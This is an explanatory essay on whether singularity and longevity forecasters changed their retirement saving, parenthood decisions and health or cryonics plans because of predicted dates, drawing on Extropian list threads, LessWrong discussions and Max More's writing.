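If he meant only that there was no workplace plan, the institute's finances could explain it. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings up to 2009, found that it depended on a few large donors and had less than a year's expenses in reserve. The reviewer expected its researchers to have to work for less than the market rate or for nothing. Yudkowsky's annual salary was about $88,000. The 2009 figure was about $95,000 because, he explained, the payroll company had included thirteen months' salary in that year. The reviewer thought he could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, received $52,083. Yudkowsky could have saved some of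 his salary, but a charity with such small reserves might have had no pension scheme whatever its staff believed about 2020.

The February 2007 blog post *What world are you going to retire into?* describes a conversation at a conference with Christine Peterson, the head of the Foresight Institute. The blogger and her boyfriend asked Peterson whether they should be saving for retirement. According to the post, she looked at them as if they were insane and said, "Of course not!" She then agreed that money was useful for now and that they should save something, but she thought they would do better to spend their resources on improving themselves.

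This is one person's memory of an undated conversation. It covers what Peterson told two other people to do, and she may have had an ordinary pension herself. With her qualification included, she advised them to save less and learn more, which plenty of people would say to a couple in their twenties. Her reasoning was more unusual. The blogger explained that thinkers like Peterson expected nanotechnology to end scarcity, after which reputation and ideas would matter more than investments.

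An anonymous reader replied that they had read Kurzweil, were in their first full-time job, and had been wondering whether to start saving for retirement. The reader concluded "'guess not", then considered saving anyway, in the hope that the government would arrange something for savers who never grew old enough to collect. Someone in a first job in 2007 would be about sixty in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, so this reader might have needed some savings even if Kurzweil was right.

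### Why the same belief leads to opposite advice

Fox's essay is mostly about why transhumanists disagreed about investing. They thought they knew something important about the future that other investors did not, so they should have been able to beat the market. Yet some said a coming singularity made investing essential, and others said it made retirement savings pointless. Fox traced the disagreement to three meanings of "singularity" that Yudkowsky had distinguished.

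On the first meaning, technology improves at an accelerating rate, as Kurzweil argued. If so, the economy will grow faster than most investors expect, which makes shares cheap today. Machines will also replace workers, making labour less valuable and ownership of the machines more valuable. Someone who believes this should buy shares early, either across the whole market or in technology companies. Longer lives would strengthen the case, because people would need more savings for a retirement of unknown length. Fox suggested buying an annuity, which pays an income until death, before insurers realised how long their customers would live. He did not address the risk that an insurer that made this mistake with all its customers would go out of business.

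But accelerating change can also be a reason not to save. If growth will make everyone rich, people gain little by spending less now to be even richer later. Fox cited the economist James Miller, who expected people to spend freely as a singularity approached, which would raise interest rates.

The second meaning is a break beyond which nobody can predict anything. Money, property and retirement might no longer exist, in which case a brokerage account would make no difference to its owner. Fox added that this was no reason to sell one's possessions, since the proceeds would be equally useless. Many followers of the preacher William Miller had sold theirs before the date in 1844 when he expected the world to end.

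The third meaning is an intelligence explosion. A mind far more powerful than any human would either promote human welfare or pursue other goals, probably with terrible results, and a pension would matter little in either case. But the people who design the first such AI might influence which outcome occurs. If so, slightly improving the odds of a good outcome would be worth more to everybody, including the designers, than any investment. Fox thought the institute's employees were acting on this argument.

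Fox admitted that for a purely selfish person the argument holds only under demanding conditions. The outcome has to be extremely good or extremely bad, a laboratory's worth of scientists must have a good chance of deciding which, and ordinary investments must be likely to lose their meaning. Even then, each person would be tempted to let somebody else do the work. Fox called this combination "a very long shot". Although his essay reports the employees' lack of a plan, it recommends hedging with ordinary investments in case "all this transhumanism stuff is poppycock", a spread of riskier technology investments, and donations to long-term research.

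Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and hedge-fund manager, was one of the institute's main donors. According to Fox, at the institute's 2007 Singularity Summit Thiel favoured investments that do well at both extremes, such as insurance companies, which would make large profits if life became very safe and which governments would have to rescue in a widespread disaster. A year later the American government did rescue the insurer AIG, but its shareholders lost nearly everything, so a rescue may not help investors.

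*Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007), a news report on the same talk, gives his reasoning more fully. Thiel thought nobody could invest for a bad singularity. Even a hidden chest of gold would be useless, because there would be nothing left to buy and someone or something would probably have taken the gold. He concluded that investors should ignore the bad outcomes and bet on the good one. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) adds that he expected a single company or team to end up worth more than everything else put together.

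The difficulty was finding that company in time. Thiel described Japan in the 1980s and the internet boom as mistaken bets on something like a singularity, and he expected most later booms to be false too. Axios pointed to the high valuations of Google and Facebook ten years after the talk, and shares in either would have been a good purchase. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist in 2007, so nobody could have invested in them then.

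Two people could therefore both expect a singularity in 2030 and disagree completely about whether to save for a pension. Saving matters more than ever if existing shareholders will own the machines, but hardly at all if governments or the machines themselves will share out the wealth, or if everybody will be dead. Forecasters in the 1990s and 2000s wrote a good deal about computing speed and almost nothing about who would own what.

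### What savers on LessWrong did

More personal accounts come from LessWrong, a discussion site the Singularity Institute founded in 2009. Around 2010, members discussed a commenter who had decided against saving for retirement. One replied that it sounded like a bad idea. Another thought his forecasts were probably off but defended him, saying he was only following his beliefs to their conclusion. The defender argued that a normal pension also relies on one set of institutions surviving for decades, and that nobody thinks savers foolish for neglecting the skills and friendships that would help them in an upheaval. The defender also referred to "token verbal support" for the conclusion, so the commenter may have talked about giving up saving without doing much about it.

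Another member thought that a singularity and a major economic upheaval were each much more likely within thirty years than the stable world retirement accounts were designed for. They also expected dollars to be worth much less to them at sixty. They had been paying 25 per cent of their pre-tax earnings into a 401(k). They had stopped paying in the maximum and were keeping a car loan they could have paid off, which makes sense for someone who expects money to matter less later. But they were still contributing, and only about 8 per cent of their savings was in anything suited to the futures they thought likely. They wrote that if they were really serious, they would empty most of the account and accept the penalty.

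This account is the best evidence that the belief changed anyone's saving, because the writer reports their own behaviour, gives the belief as the reason, and had been saving heavily before. The change was quite small, and the writer was embarrassed that it was not larger.

Some members had similar fears but decided to save. In a later discussion on the site, one wrote about investing 60 to 80 per cent of their income, partly because they worried that many people would become unemployable. Another worried about machines replacing workers and thought that owning a lot of capital was the best protection. A third wanted to have money available for life extension or mental enhancement when these came on the market.

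In *Saving for the long term*, Adam Zerner (2015), who was twenty-two and had just started work, asked whether he should put money into a 401(k). He thought he would probably be comfortable in old age without saving, because a singularity or ordinary growth would make everyone rich, one of his future start-ups would succeed, or he would be happy to keep working. He relied for the singularity on a survey of experts, whose median answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

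One of the other members pointed out that the survey's dates were for AI at roughly human level, and that the same experts expected superintelligence about twenty years later. Another suspected that the survey overrepresented researchers who expect a singularity soon, because those who think it is centuries away leave the subject for something like image recognition, while the rest stay and become "experts" on it. Zerner had also calculated that ten start-up attempts with a 50 per cent chance each would almost certainly produce a success, but someone who fails several times has learned that their chances were probably never that high.

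A financial planner who joined the discussion accepted Zerner's forecast for the sake of argument and still advised him to save. For most clients, the planner aimed for less than a 1 per cent chance of running out of money. Relying on the singularity would not meet that standard if there was even a 5 or 10 per cent chance that it would not come, or would not provide what Zerner wanted. The planner disclosed that he earned money from selling life insurance, but his argument for saving does not depend on Zerner buying any.

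Another member argued, much as Thiel did, that savings will make no difference if wealth is shared equally after a singularity, but could matter enormously if it isn't. He thought people should therefore save for the unequal outcome, and for illness, burnout or slower progress. He was putting about 7 per cent of his income into retirement accounts and considerably more into other investments. He acknowledged the strong counterargument that money spent now might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which was also Fox's argument for working on the AI instead of saving.

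Zerner was not persuaded by most of this. The thread doesn't record whether he opened the account.

### What ten years without saving would cost

Imagine someone who starts work in 2001 and can save $5,000 at the end of each year until 2026. She believes the Singularity Institute's guess of 2008 or 2010, spends the money instead, and starts saving ten years late, when the date has passed. If savings grow at a rate r for n years, the final amount is:

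5,000 × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) / r

At 7 per cent, 25 years of saving gives about $316,000 and 15 years gives about $126,000. The delay leaves her with about $191,000 less, in exchange for $50,000 of earlier spending. To catch up, she would have to save about $12,600 a year from 2011 instead of $5,000.

The result depends heavily on the rate of return. Spending the money is the better bet only if she is sure enough that her savings will be worthless by the end. The last column below shows how sure she would have to be, assuming she values a dollar equally whenever she spends it.

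| Yearly return | Saving for 25 years | Starting ten years late | Cost of the delay | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $125,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 | 0% |
| 4% | $208,000 | $100,000 | $108,000 | 54% |
| 7% | $316,000 | $126,000 | $191,000 | 74% |
| 15% | $1,064,000 | $238,000 | $826,000 | 94% |

The 7 per cent row overstates the return on saving if it ignores inflation. With inflation at 3 per cent, her real return is about 4 per cent, and she would need to be only a little more than half sure. Most people would want to be surer than that, because being poor at seventy is much worse than having slightly less to spend at thirty.

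The bottom row is a problem for anyone who took Kurzweil's view. If technology makes the economy grow faster than investors expect, early savings earn more, so the people who were right about accelerating change lost the most by not investing in it. Technology shares have risen much faster than 7 per cent a year since Fox wrote. A bitcoin cost a few dollars then and has since sold for more than $100,000. A believer who skipped the 401(k) but bought either may now be far richer than a careful saver. But such people were still investing, and nobody knows how many there were compared with those who spent the money.

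If an employer adds 50 cents for every dollar, the cost of the delay at 7 per cent rises to about $286,000. Even somebody certain that the world would end in 2010 should usually have taken the employer's money. A worker who pays in $1,000 and receives a $500 match can leave the job, withdraw the $1,500, pay a 10 per cent penalty and still have $1,350 before income tax, which they would also have owed on the salary. The planner in Zerner's discussion gave the same advice, provided the worker stays long enough to keep the match.

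Starting late is also sometimes sensible for reasons unrelated to AI. Fortune (2021) described a model by the economist John Shoven in which a graduate earns 42 per cent as much at 25 as at the peak of their career and safe investments return nothing after inflation. Saving at 25 makes little sense for this graduate, who will be much richer at 50. To get the most satisfaction over their lifetime, they would not start saving until 41, and then only if an employer added 50 per cent.

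The outcome also depends on what the money was spent on. Peterson advised people to invest in themselves. If ten years of courses, books and time to study raised the later take-home pay of the woman in the example by about $7,600 a year, she could save the increase from 2011 and finish with the same amount. A programmer might well get a raise of that size.

Low pay probably cost people at the Singularity Institute more than any decision about a pension. Someone who gave up $30,000 a year in salary for ten years lost $300,000 before any investment returns, six times what the woman in the example failed to save. The staff may have thought the work was worth it. People who join now give up less, since the institute, now called MIRI, recently advertised policy jobs paying $100,000 to $300,000 a year.

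### How many people acted on it?

Probably not many people stopped saving for retirement because of these predictions, but nobody appears to have counted. One LessWrong member reduced their retirement contributions, and another at least talked about making none. The others are an unknown number of employees at one small charity and anyone who followed Peterson's advice.

An empty retirement account doesn't by itself show that someone stopped saving because of a singularity prediction. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Our Ridiculous Approach to Retirement* (2012), 75 per cent of Americans nearing retirement in 2010 had less than $30,000 in their retirement accounts, and very few of them can have been expecting a singularity. It is also hard to attribute low savings to Elon Musk's recent advice not to save, which Fortune reported alongside a survey in which only 55 per cent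 of American adults had three months' expenses set aside. To show that a prediction changed people's saving, a researcher would need to find people who had been saving and stopped, or who could easily have saved but gave the singularity as their reason not to.

Miller predicted that if many people expected to be rich or dead within twenty years, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. This offers a rough check on whether the wider public was saving less because it expected a singularity. In 2021, when Fortune described Shoven's model, safe returns were instead around zero after inflation, though interest rates have many causes.

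Even prominent believers kept investing as though money would still matter. Kurzweil started a hedge fund called FatKat, which used algorithms to try to beat the market, and Thiel also ran a hedge fund.

The example suggests that people could sincerely expect a singularity and still save for retirement. At a return of 7 per cent, a person who was 70 per cent sure that savings would become worthless still had a reason to save, and few of the early forecasters were that sure of a date, let alone of what would happen to money afterwards. Some savers may not have really believed in a singularity, as the member who was still paying into a 401(k) suspected of themselves.

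## Did the predictions affect whether people had children?

Extropians argued about whether to have children, but there is very little evidence that their predictions changed what they did. Anyone who did delay parenthood because they expected a singularity could have lost more than someone who neglected a pension. A couple who put off having children for ten years may find that they can't have any, whereas someone who stops saving for that long can make up part of the loss by saving more later.

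### A husband asks for advice

On 11 June 2001, a man who had long read the Extropians list without posting wrote to it for help, under the heading *Godhood vs Children*. He did not want a child, but his wife had decided she must try to have one. He asked how anyone could combine children with goals too large for a normal lifespan. His own were to improve himself radically, help legalise drugs, end intellectual property, extend the maximum human lifespan and eventually become posthuman. "Who has time for kids?" he wrote. He knew that some of the posters he most admired had children and others did not, and he wanted to know why.

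His reluctance probably didn't come from a short timeline. He thought extending the human lifespan would take several decades, and he listed becoming posthuman as a long-term goal. He had also shared his story with two online support groups, one about marriage and one for people who don't want children.

Yudkowsky replied about forty minutes later. He had no children, and a month later he would give the list his "cast-iron guarantee" against dying of old age. He first wondered whether he wanted to give advice that might decide whether another human being existed. Then he told the man "to not worry about either overpopulation or wasting your limited lifespan", and added, "We can take care of that for you." He signed the message as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, so "we" probably meant the institute.

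With those worries set aside, Yudkowsky thought the man should ask himself how he felt about babies, toddlers, preteens and teenagers, and whether his current or expected accomplishments made his time too valuable to spend raising a child. Finally, Yudkowsky asked, "Do you really want to bring a child into a pre-Singularity world?" He noted that this question would not matter if the wife was going to have a child regardless, or if the couple adopted. He also mentioned that she could use a sperm bank and hire a nanny, but called this a "silly hacker-solution" that might be unfair to the child and hard on the marriage.

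Yudkowsky did not argue for or against having the child. He answered the man's objection by promising him far more than a normal lifespan, but the same belief gave the man two new objections. If a singularity is a few years away, people who survive it will have plenty of time for children afterwards, and the little time left before it is valuable to anyone whose work might affect how it turns out. The second objection was weaker for a man who wanted to legalise drugs than for one who was trying to build a seed AI.

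### Arguments that depended on a date

Waiting for a better world before having children makes sense only if that world will arrive while the couple can still have them, or if it will let them have children at any age. A woman who was thirty in 2001 would have been thirty-seven in 2008, the earlier of the Singularity Institute's two best guesses, and would still have had a fair chance of a child if the singularity hadn't happened by then. If she had waited until 2020, the end of the institute's range, she would have been forty-nine and relying on the singularity to restore her fertility.

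List members also disagreed about whether waiting could benefit the child. One suggested that the right question was whether a person would rather have been born after the singularity. Another answered that, because the singularity had not happened yet, this was the same as asking whether the person would rather never have been born. A child conceived in 2015 would be a different person from one conceived in 2001, so waiting could not give the 2001 child a better life. He added that the existing world had been good enough for his father and him, and that anyone who insisted on a utopia would never have children.

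Yudkowsky agreed that he had none, but said he had meant the question seriously. He saw some advantages in being born before the singularity. Only about six billion people would ever be able to say they had been alive before it, though he hoped transhumans would have better things to care about. A child born early might also help to bring the singularity about, but would have to grow up "tearingly fast" to have a real effect, even if the internet gave power to thirteen-year-olds. He thought a child raised as an extropian would have a better chance than most.

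A child conceived that summer would have been six in 2008, thirteen in 2015 and eighteen in 2020. By the dates Yudkowsky predicted, the child would almost certainly have been too young to help. They would now be twenty-four, old enough to work at an AI company.

Robert Bradbury, another regular on the list, rejected the choice in the thread's title. He thought that if things went well, most people who wanted to become posthuman would be able to, and that the population could not grow fast enough to prevent it. He also thought that the people who would decide the outcome were almost certainly alive already, probably aged between fifteen and forty-five. He doubted that he could speed up or delay events by more than about two years, so he saw little point in forgoing children to save time for the cause. He doubted that anyone past their teens would be flexible enough to keep up with a singularity,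 but thought that children who had learned to adapt quickly might drag their parents "(kicking and screaming) into the future".

His last argument works only if the singularity comes while the child is a flexible teenager, which for a child born in 2002 means between about 2015 and 2021. If it had come in 2008, the child would have been six, too young to help anyone through it.

A woman two years over Bradbury's age limit replied that she was "still not a fossil". She thought people had much more influence than they let themselves believe, and that telling themselves otherwise could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If she was right, time spent on the cause was worth more than Bradbury supposed, and his case for having children was weaker.

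A distant date could also be a reason to have more children. Years later, a LessWrong commenter argued that if the singularity was more than fifty years away, the site's readers would affect it more by averaging four children each than by mentoring and writing. If it was more than eighty years away, they might do best to copy the Amish, who have large families young. The commenter cited the growth of the Amish population from 5,000 in 1920 to 249,000 in 2010, a doubling about every sixteen years. The argument depends on children keeping their parents' values, and it is no reason to have a child if the singularity is ten years away.

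### Arguments that did not need one

Finney, the programmer who had defended Vinge in 1998, disagreed that the man's goals were a reason not to have children. He wrote that many people with children had been very productive, and that nobody could show in general that they would have done more without them. No one can spend all their time on causes anyway, he argued, and children remind people who get lost in abstractions that real future generations depend on their work. A child might also come to share a parent's views and help with the cause. None of these arguments depended on when, or whether, the singularity came.

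He argued in part that children need not take much of a father's time. Fathers had historically been out for most of the day, he said, and since the wife was the one who wanted a child, she could agree to do most of the work. He admitted that this was "not politically correct". It also addresses the objection about time only for the husband, since the wife would have to spend that time instead.

A mother on the list supported Finney from her own experience. She had raised her daughter mostly as a single parent and still had more time to read and learn than the average person. She did this by giving up regular work and building a cheap house in the woods, where they lived on almost no money. Her story suggests that a parent can keep time for larger projects by giving up income, though this would not have suited everyone.

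Another reply compared having children to learning to climb or writing a doctoral dissertation, where the hardship comes early and the rewards come later. The writer thought an extropian would "sorely err" in avoiding parenthood merely because it might get in the way of godhood. He mentioned no date, but his comparison partly depends on one. If everyone is going to die in seven years, a couple who have a baby now will go through most of the early hardship and miss many of the later rewards.

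### Did anyone put off having children?

The thread is good evidence of how some extropians thought about parenthood, but not of how many acted on those thoughts. In these replies, no one said they had given up having a child because of a predicted date. The woman who disagreed with Bradbury came closest to expressing regret. She wrote that she knew what it was to refuse much of what life can hold while waiting for the "right time" and the "right work", and warned that this "can also be a wasting game". She did not say she had been waiting to have children or waiting for a singularity.

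The closest case to a real postponement appears in a list member's message from September 2000. The writer's partner had a partly genetic fertility problem and did not think people should pass on genetic sterility. She was also about fifteen years older than the writer and approaching menopause. The writer concluded that they would probably have no children unless both genetic modification and "age-regression technology" arrived in their lifetimes, and called this a shame because they would both have loved to have some.

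In this case, the prediction was an argument for having a child sooner. The writer tried to persuade her that doctors would soon be able to correct genetic problems, so a child who inherited the condition would not have to suffer from it for long. She wanted to wait until the techniques were proven. Her caution about the technology, her age and her medical condition explain the delay better than any belief in a singularity.

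Optimism about the future also encouraged at least one person to become a parent. In May 1997, a member who was having a child called it "a bit of a crapshoot" but hoped that freedom and scientific progress would win out. The member also suggested that forward-thinking people should have children to counter the "reproductive forces of the moronic masses", and joked that their child could be the next Max More.

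Some extropians had children but rarely mentioned them on the list. In November 1998, after Finney mentioned that his son had grabbed his new copy of a book by Moravec, one reader joked that he had begun to think "all extropians are sterile", because in several thousand messages he had never before seen anyone mention something their child had done. Another member replied that he had three children, aged five years, twenty months and six weeks. The engineer Carl Feynman, who discovered the extropians in about 1992 and has stayed in those circles since, has two. Parents on the list mostly wrote about its subject, nanotechnology, so how rarely they mentioned children is weak evidence of how many they had.

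*Now That I'm Younger, I'm Thinking About Becoming a Father*, a fictional piece in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, contains a memorable statement of the case for postponing children. It is set in the 2050s and narrated by a transhumanist who is about to turn 100. He recalls joking to his wife, "We'll have kids when we're younger," but the couple had already decided before they married in 2000 that they didn't want children. Some real transhumanists may also have talked about having children later because it was a lighter answer than saying they didn't want to be parents.

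Later discussions suggest that predicted dates were not a major concern for most people in these circles. *Should you have children? All LessWrong posts about the topic* summarises the site's 26 posts tagged "family planning", the oldest from 2010. For the first decade, members mainly discussed whether children make parents happy, how much time and money they take, and whether people should have them to pass on good values. One participant in 2010 recalled strong social pressure against having children in the 1980s, partly because people thought the world was too horrible for them, so educated people had reasons unrelated to AI to avoid parenthood. The first post in the collection to ask directly whether AI timelines were too short for children appeared in December 2022, and many more people now take that question seriously. The collection may omit untagged posts, and the commenter who admired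 the Amish had connected family size with the singularity's date well before then.

To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare extropians with other programmers of the same age, sex and education, many of whom also had no children. Even a clear difference would not prove that the predictions caused it, because people who don't want children may find it easier to join a movement that expects to remake the world.

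### Growing up in a transhumanist family

Some transhumanists who did have children brought them up to expect a very different future. In his reply to the reluctant husband, Finney recommended bedtime stories about posthumanity. "Don't teach them that they are going to die," he wrote. He suggested telling them instead that science would someday, hopefully soon, make death unnecessary, and that Daddy had to work hard to help the scientists. A few months later another member half-jokingly suggested "transhumanist kindergartens". When someone objected that parents should just help children think for themselves, the member agreed that the aim was to educate children without indoctrinating them.

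A commenter who grew up in such a home wrote on LessWrong in the 2020s about asking their parents, at age five, whether they would die someday. Their mother replied that everybody else expected to grow old and die, but "we'll fix aging before you get old." If that turned out to be wrong, she said, the family would bring them back. The parents were arranging cryonics for the whole household and had shelves of books by Drexler and by Robert Ettinger, who started the cryonics movement. The commenter did not feel the burden of expecting to die until October 2014.

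The mother's promise is a prediction about ageing, not the singularity, and it has no target year. Scientists would have about sixty years to make it come true for a five-year-old.

In an earlier introduction on the same site, what appears to be the same person told the story differently. There, the parents answered that they were signing everyone up for cryonics, so that if any of them died, "they'll just bring us back". The child was so excited about signing the life insurance policy that they misspelled their own name. On the way out of the office, they asked whether they were immortal now, and leapt for joy when their parents said yes. The writer warned that they did not trust their memory. Both versions include cryonics, but the forecast about ageing appears only in the later one, so the commenter may have added it over the years.

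The earlier account is also more critical of how this belief affected its writer. The writer was grateful never to have learned to be terrified of death, but thought the belief had made them complacent. As a teenager, they missed opportunities because they were scared and could always find an excuse. They would take the easier route and tell themselves that if they didn't like where it led, they could "backtrack and correct course in fifty years or so".

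This is probably the clearest description of how such an expectation affected a child, though one person's memories can't show how common the experience was. Other children may have had a similar start. In *Normal Cryonics*, Yudkowsky (2010) described a gathering in Florida where he met children whose parents had signed them up for cryonics the day they were born. He told readers that if they could afford to do the same for their children and didn't, they were lousy parents. The introduction's writer met him at a conference for young cryonicists the same month, and later credited him and LessWrong with ending the habit of assuming that there would always be more time.

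## Did they expect to be saved from ageing, and how did they plan for it?

Many of them did, because people who expected superhuman AI usually also expected it to cure ageing, or to copy human minds into computers, soon after it arrived. They thought that anyone who lived until then might never have to die, while someone who died even a year earlier would miss the chance. An error of five years in the predicted date could therefore matter enormously to a forecaster of seventy-five, though it hardly mattered to one of twenty-one.

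Others hoped that medicine would save them even without superhuman AI. They looked forward to longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of life expectancy per year, so that a person's expected death keeps moving further away. In his 2022 essay *Cryonics as Plan A*, More, then 58, used himself as an example. He imagined treatments that would let him age by only eight months a year at 65, six at 70 and three at 75. At 80 he would stop getting any closer to dying of old age. But if medicine was adding only three months a year by then, he would die just a few years later than people do now.

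Believers therefore had to stay alive until they could be saved from ageing, and they needed a backup plan in case they died first.

### Staying alive long enough

Ray Kurzweil openly planned his health around his forecasts. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage*, a health guide subtitled "Live Long Enough to Live Forever". In *The Singularity Is Near*, a year later, he wrote that he took 250 pills a day. He predicted human-level AI for 2029, when he will turn 81, and the singularity for 2045, when he will turn 97. When the book came out, an average American man of his age could expect to live to about 80, not long enough to see either.

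Life-extension enthusiasts had been taking experimental mixtures for decades. Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw's *Life Extension* (1983) described the authors' own regimen, which included very large doses of vitamins, thyroid extract, a food preservative and L-Dopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease. More says later research found that some of these substances help some people in some ways, but none extends the maximum human lifespan. The regimen also left out vitamin D, one of the few supplements he considers clearly worthwhile.

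A harder regimen was calorie restriction, which means eating much less than usual without becoming malnourished. It lengthens life in many species, especially short-lived ones. Its best-known advocate was More's friend Roy Walford, who wrote *The 120 Year Diet* and was the physician in the first crew to live inside Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona. He died of a nerve disease in 2004, at seventy-nine, which is little evidence for or against the diet. Experiments on rhesus monkeys are more informative, but their results conflict. Monkeys fed 30 per cent less lived longer in a Wisconsin study, while another American study found no improvement in survival. More expects calorie restriction to lengthen human life only very modestly, and to leave people cold and hungry, with no sex drive and fewer reserves to survive an infection.

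Aubrey de Grey, an English researcher who treats ageing as damage that engineers could learn to repair, has been among the most hopeful people in the field. But he did not restrict his calories, according to BreakerMag's *The Bitcoiners Who Want to Defeat Death*, and said in a documentary in 2007 that he had "the right genes for beer".

Looking after one's health is a low-risk way to act on a singularity prediction. Exercise and a decent diet are worthwhile even if no cure for ageing ever comes. The pills are harder to defend, because they cost money and some may do harm.

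### Cryonics as a hedge

Some believers signed up for cryonics, usually with Alcor, a non-profit in Arizona, in case they died of something no diet could prevent, such as a car crash or a brain tumour. Members typically pay with a life insurance policy, which is cheap for people who buy it young.

The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle describes cryonics as a clinical trial whose results will take a century. He writes that people who can't wait that long have to ask whether they would rather be in the control group or the experimental group. His comparison leaves out the price, which only the experimental group pays. Merkle's website also linked to a list of people in computing who had signed up for cryonics. The Boston Globe (1998) counted 26 of them, 25 of them men, and noted that most lived in California.

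How an early singularity date affects the case for cryonics depends on a person's health. A healthy thirty-year-old who expects to be rescued within ten years needs cryonics only in case of an accident or a rare illness. Someone who is already dying has more reason to sign up, because a provider such as Alcor would have to look after the body for a few decades instead of a few centuries. Kim Suozzi was twenty-three and had brain cancer when she told the economist James Miller that the plausibility of Kurzweil's analysis was a big part of her interest in cryonics. She could not afford it and was trying to raise the money when Alcor agreed to cover the full cost. She died in January 2013, and Alcor preserved her brain. Hers is one of the few cases in which someone cited a singularity forecast while making such a decision.

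Hal Finney had advised other extropians not to teach their children that they were going to die. He developed motor neurone disease and died in August 2014, aged fifty-eight. Alcor preserved his body through cryonics, his hedge against dying before ageing could be cured.

Other extropians connected cryonics with practical planning for the future. Regina Pancake, who made props for science-fiction films, told McClellan in 1995 that she had signed up after a car crash left her shaken, and had come to the extropians through cryonics. She said that signing up immediately gave a person a practical attitude to the future. Romana Machado, a software tester at Apple, had published a list of five things people could do to fight entropy. It included both a cryonics contract and a plan for one's financial future, so she evidently saw no conflict between preparing to be frozen and preparing for an ordinary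 old age.

Signing up for cryonics could also be a comfort. The LessWrong commenter whose parents had enrolled the whole family later helped others join, and in a comment on *requiem for a transhuman timeline* described watching a "profound weight" lift from people who trusted that cryonics would save them if all else failed. That relief is real even if nobody is ever revived, but it might also make people careless, as the commenter had found in their teens.

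James Miller, who had signed up for cryonics himself, wrote in his article about Suozzi that fewer than 3,000 people had ever registered. Even among rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong, only a minority seem to have signed up, according to *why rationalists are not much concerned about mortality*. The post adds that even a ridiculously optimistic 80 per cent chance of success would be worse than the odds of surviving Russian roulette, which are about 83 per cent with one bullet in six chambers.

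### Max More changes the order of his plans

Most members of these circles called cryonics their "plan B". Kurzweil called it his "Plan D", since his first three plans were not to die. In his 2022 essay, More argued that cryonics should be plan A.

He wrote that from the late 1970s until the end of the 1980s he had expected people to start living much longer "in the very near future". At fourteen he read a magazine article by the novelist Robert Anton Wilson, "Next Stop, Immortality", which contained almost the whole idea of escape velocity. Wilson argued that if scientists only doubled the human lifespan in this generation, people would live long enough to see it tripled, and then to see the breakthrough after that.

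The November 1978 article also collected expert forecasts. In 1964 a group of scientists had predicted chemical control of ageing by the early twenty-first century. Two polls in 1969 gave dates between 1993 and 2017, and the ageing researcher Bernard Strehler expected the breakthrough between 1981 and 2001. All of those dates have passed. More concluded that if there is a curve leading to escape velocity, it "has been shifting away from us for decades".

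He then turned to American life expectancy, which should be rising faster and faster if escape velocity is close.

| Year | At birth | Further years at 65 | Further years at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 73.7 | – | 10.4 |
| 2000 | 76.8 | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| 2010 | 78.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 |
| 2018 | 78.7 | 19.5 | 12.3 |

Life expectancy at 65 is a better measure of progress against ageing than the first column, which looks worst but is pulled down by overdoses and other deaths among younger adults. Life expectancy at 65 rose by about 0.15 years per year in the 2000s and 0.05 per year from 2010 to 2018. Escape velocity requires a gain of a full year per year, so progress was about seven times too slow in the 2000s and twenty times too slow afterwards.

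In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast lifespans of over 100 by 2019 and around 120 by 2029. The first figure was more than twenty years too high. In 2017 he said that the general public would probably reach longevity escape velocity in another ten to twelve years, between 2027 and 2029. Max More thought Kurzweil's forecasts had generally done better than those of anyone else he knew, but he did not believe this one. He also warned that somebody could avoid admitting failure by claiming that a new treatment had already achieved escape velocity and that nobody would know for decades, because the only way to find out how long people will live is to wait.

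Since More wrote, American life expectancy has recovered from the pandemic. It fell to 76.4 in 2021 and reached a record 79.0 in 2024, but that is only 0.3 years above the figure for 2010. It would have to rise by another 41 years to reach 120 by 2029. The better reason for hope now is that AI might speed up the research. One view in the discussion of why rationalists worry so little about mortality is that human-level AI will probably arrive before people discover, without its help, a treatment that adds decades of life. More's extrapolation does not account for this, though even a very capable AI might have to wait years for the results of a trial on human ageing.

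Researchers do not agree on what ageing is, either. At an Alcor conference in 2012, More heard three well-informed speakers defend three different theories. If ageing is accumulated damage, progress will probably be gradual. If the body is programmed to age, a single discovery might add many years, but nobody can use a trend to predict when it will happen.

More's case against relying on life extension is strong, but he says much less about whether cryonics works. Wilson's article also cited a 1975 poll in which most experts in the field expected cryonic freezing to be perfected and perfectly safe by 2000. That forecast failed too, but More does not count it against cryonics, his new plan A. He was not neutral, since he had run Alcor for most of the 2010s, and the essay ends by recommending it.

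He is more persuasive about the harm false hope does. Some people who like the idea of cryonics put off joining because they expect medicine to save them first, or never get round to it. He describes a man who develops an autoimmune disease and can no longer get insurance, and a woman who finally applies at 74 and can't afford the premiums. He says some of his examples are real and some hypothetical, but doesn't say which.

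More had not made this mistake. He was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, as a student at Oxford in the mid-1980s, when by his own account he still expected great advances soon. He kept this hedge as his confidence faded. When he changed his mind in 2022, he therefore didn't need to change his own arrangements, and he told readers who had already signed up that they didn't need to either.

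### Did they choose dates they would live to see?

People who hope a singularity will save them have a motive to believe it will come in time. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Her former colleague, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, described it in his book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* reprints. Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their consciousness into computers, and plotted the dates they gave against the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the predicted date matched the seventieth birthday year for every one of them.

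Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, collected a new set of singularity predictions for *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He named a law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. The law says that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the forecaster's lifetime. But his evidence was much weaker than hers. Even though he assumed that all the forecasters on his chart would live to 100, only half had predicted a singularity within their lifetimes. A LessWrong member who knew some of the forecasters thought the single dates Kelly had given them were misleading, in some cases grossly so.

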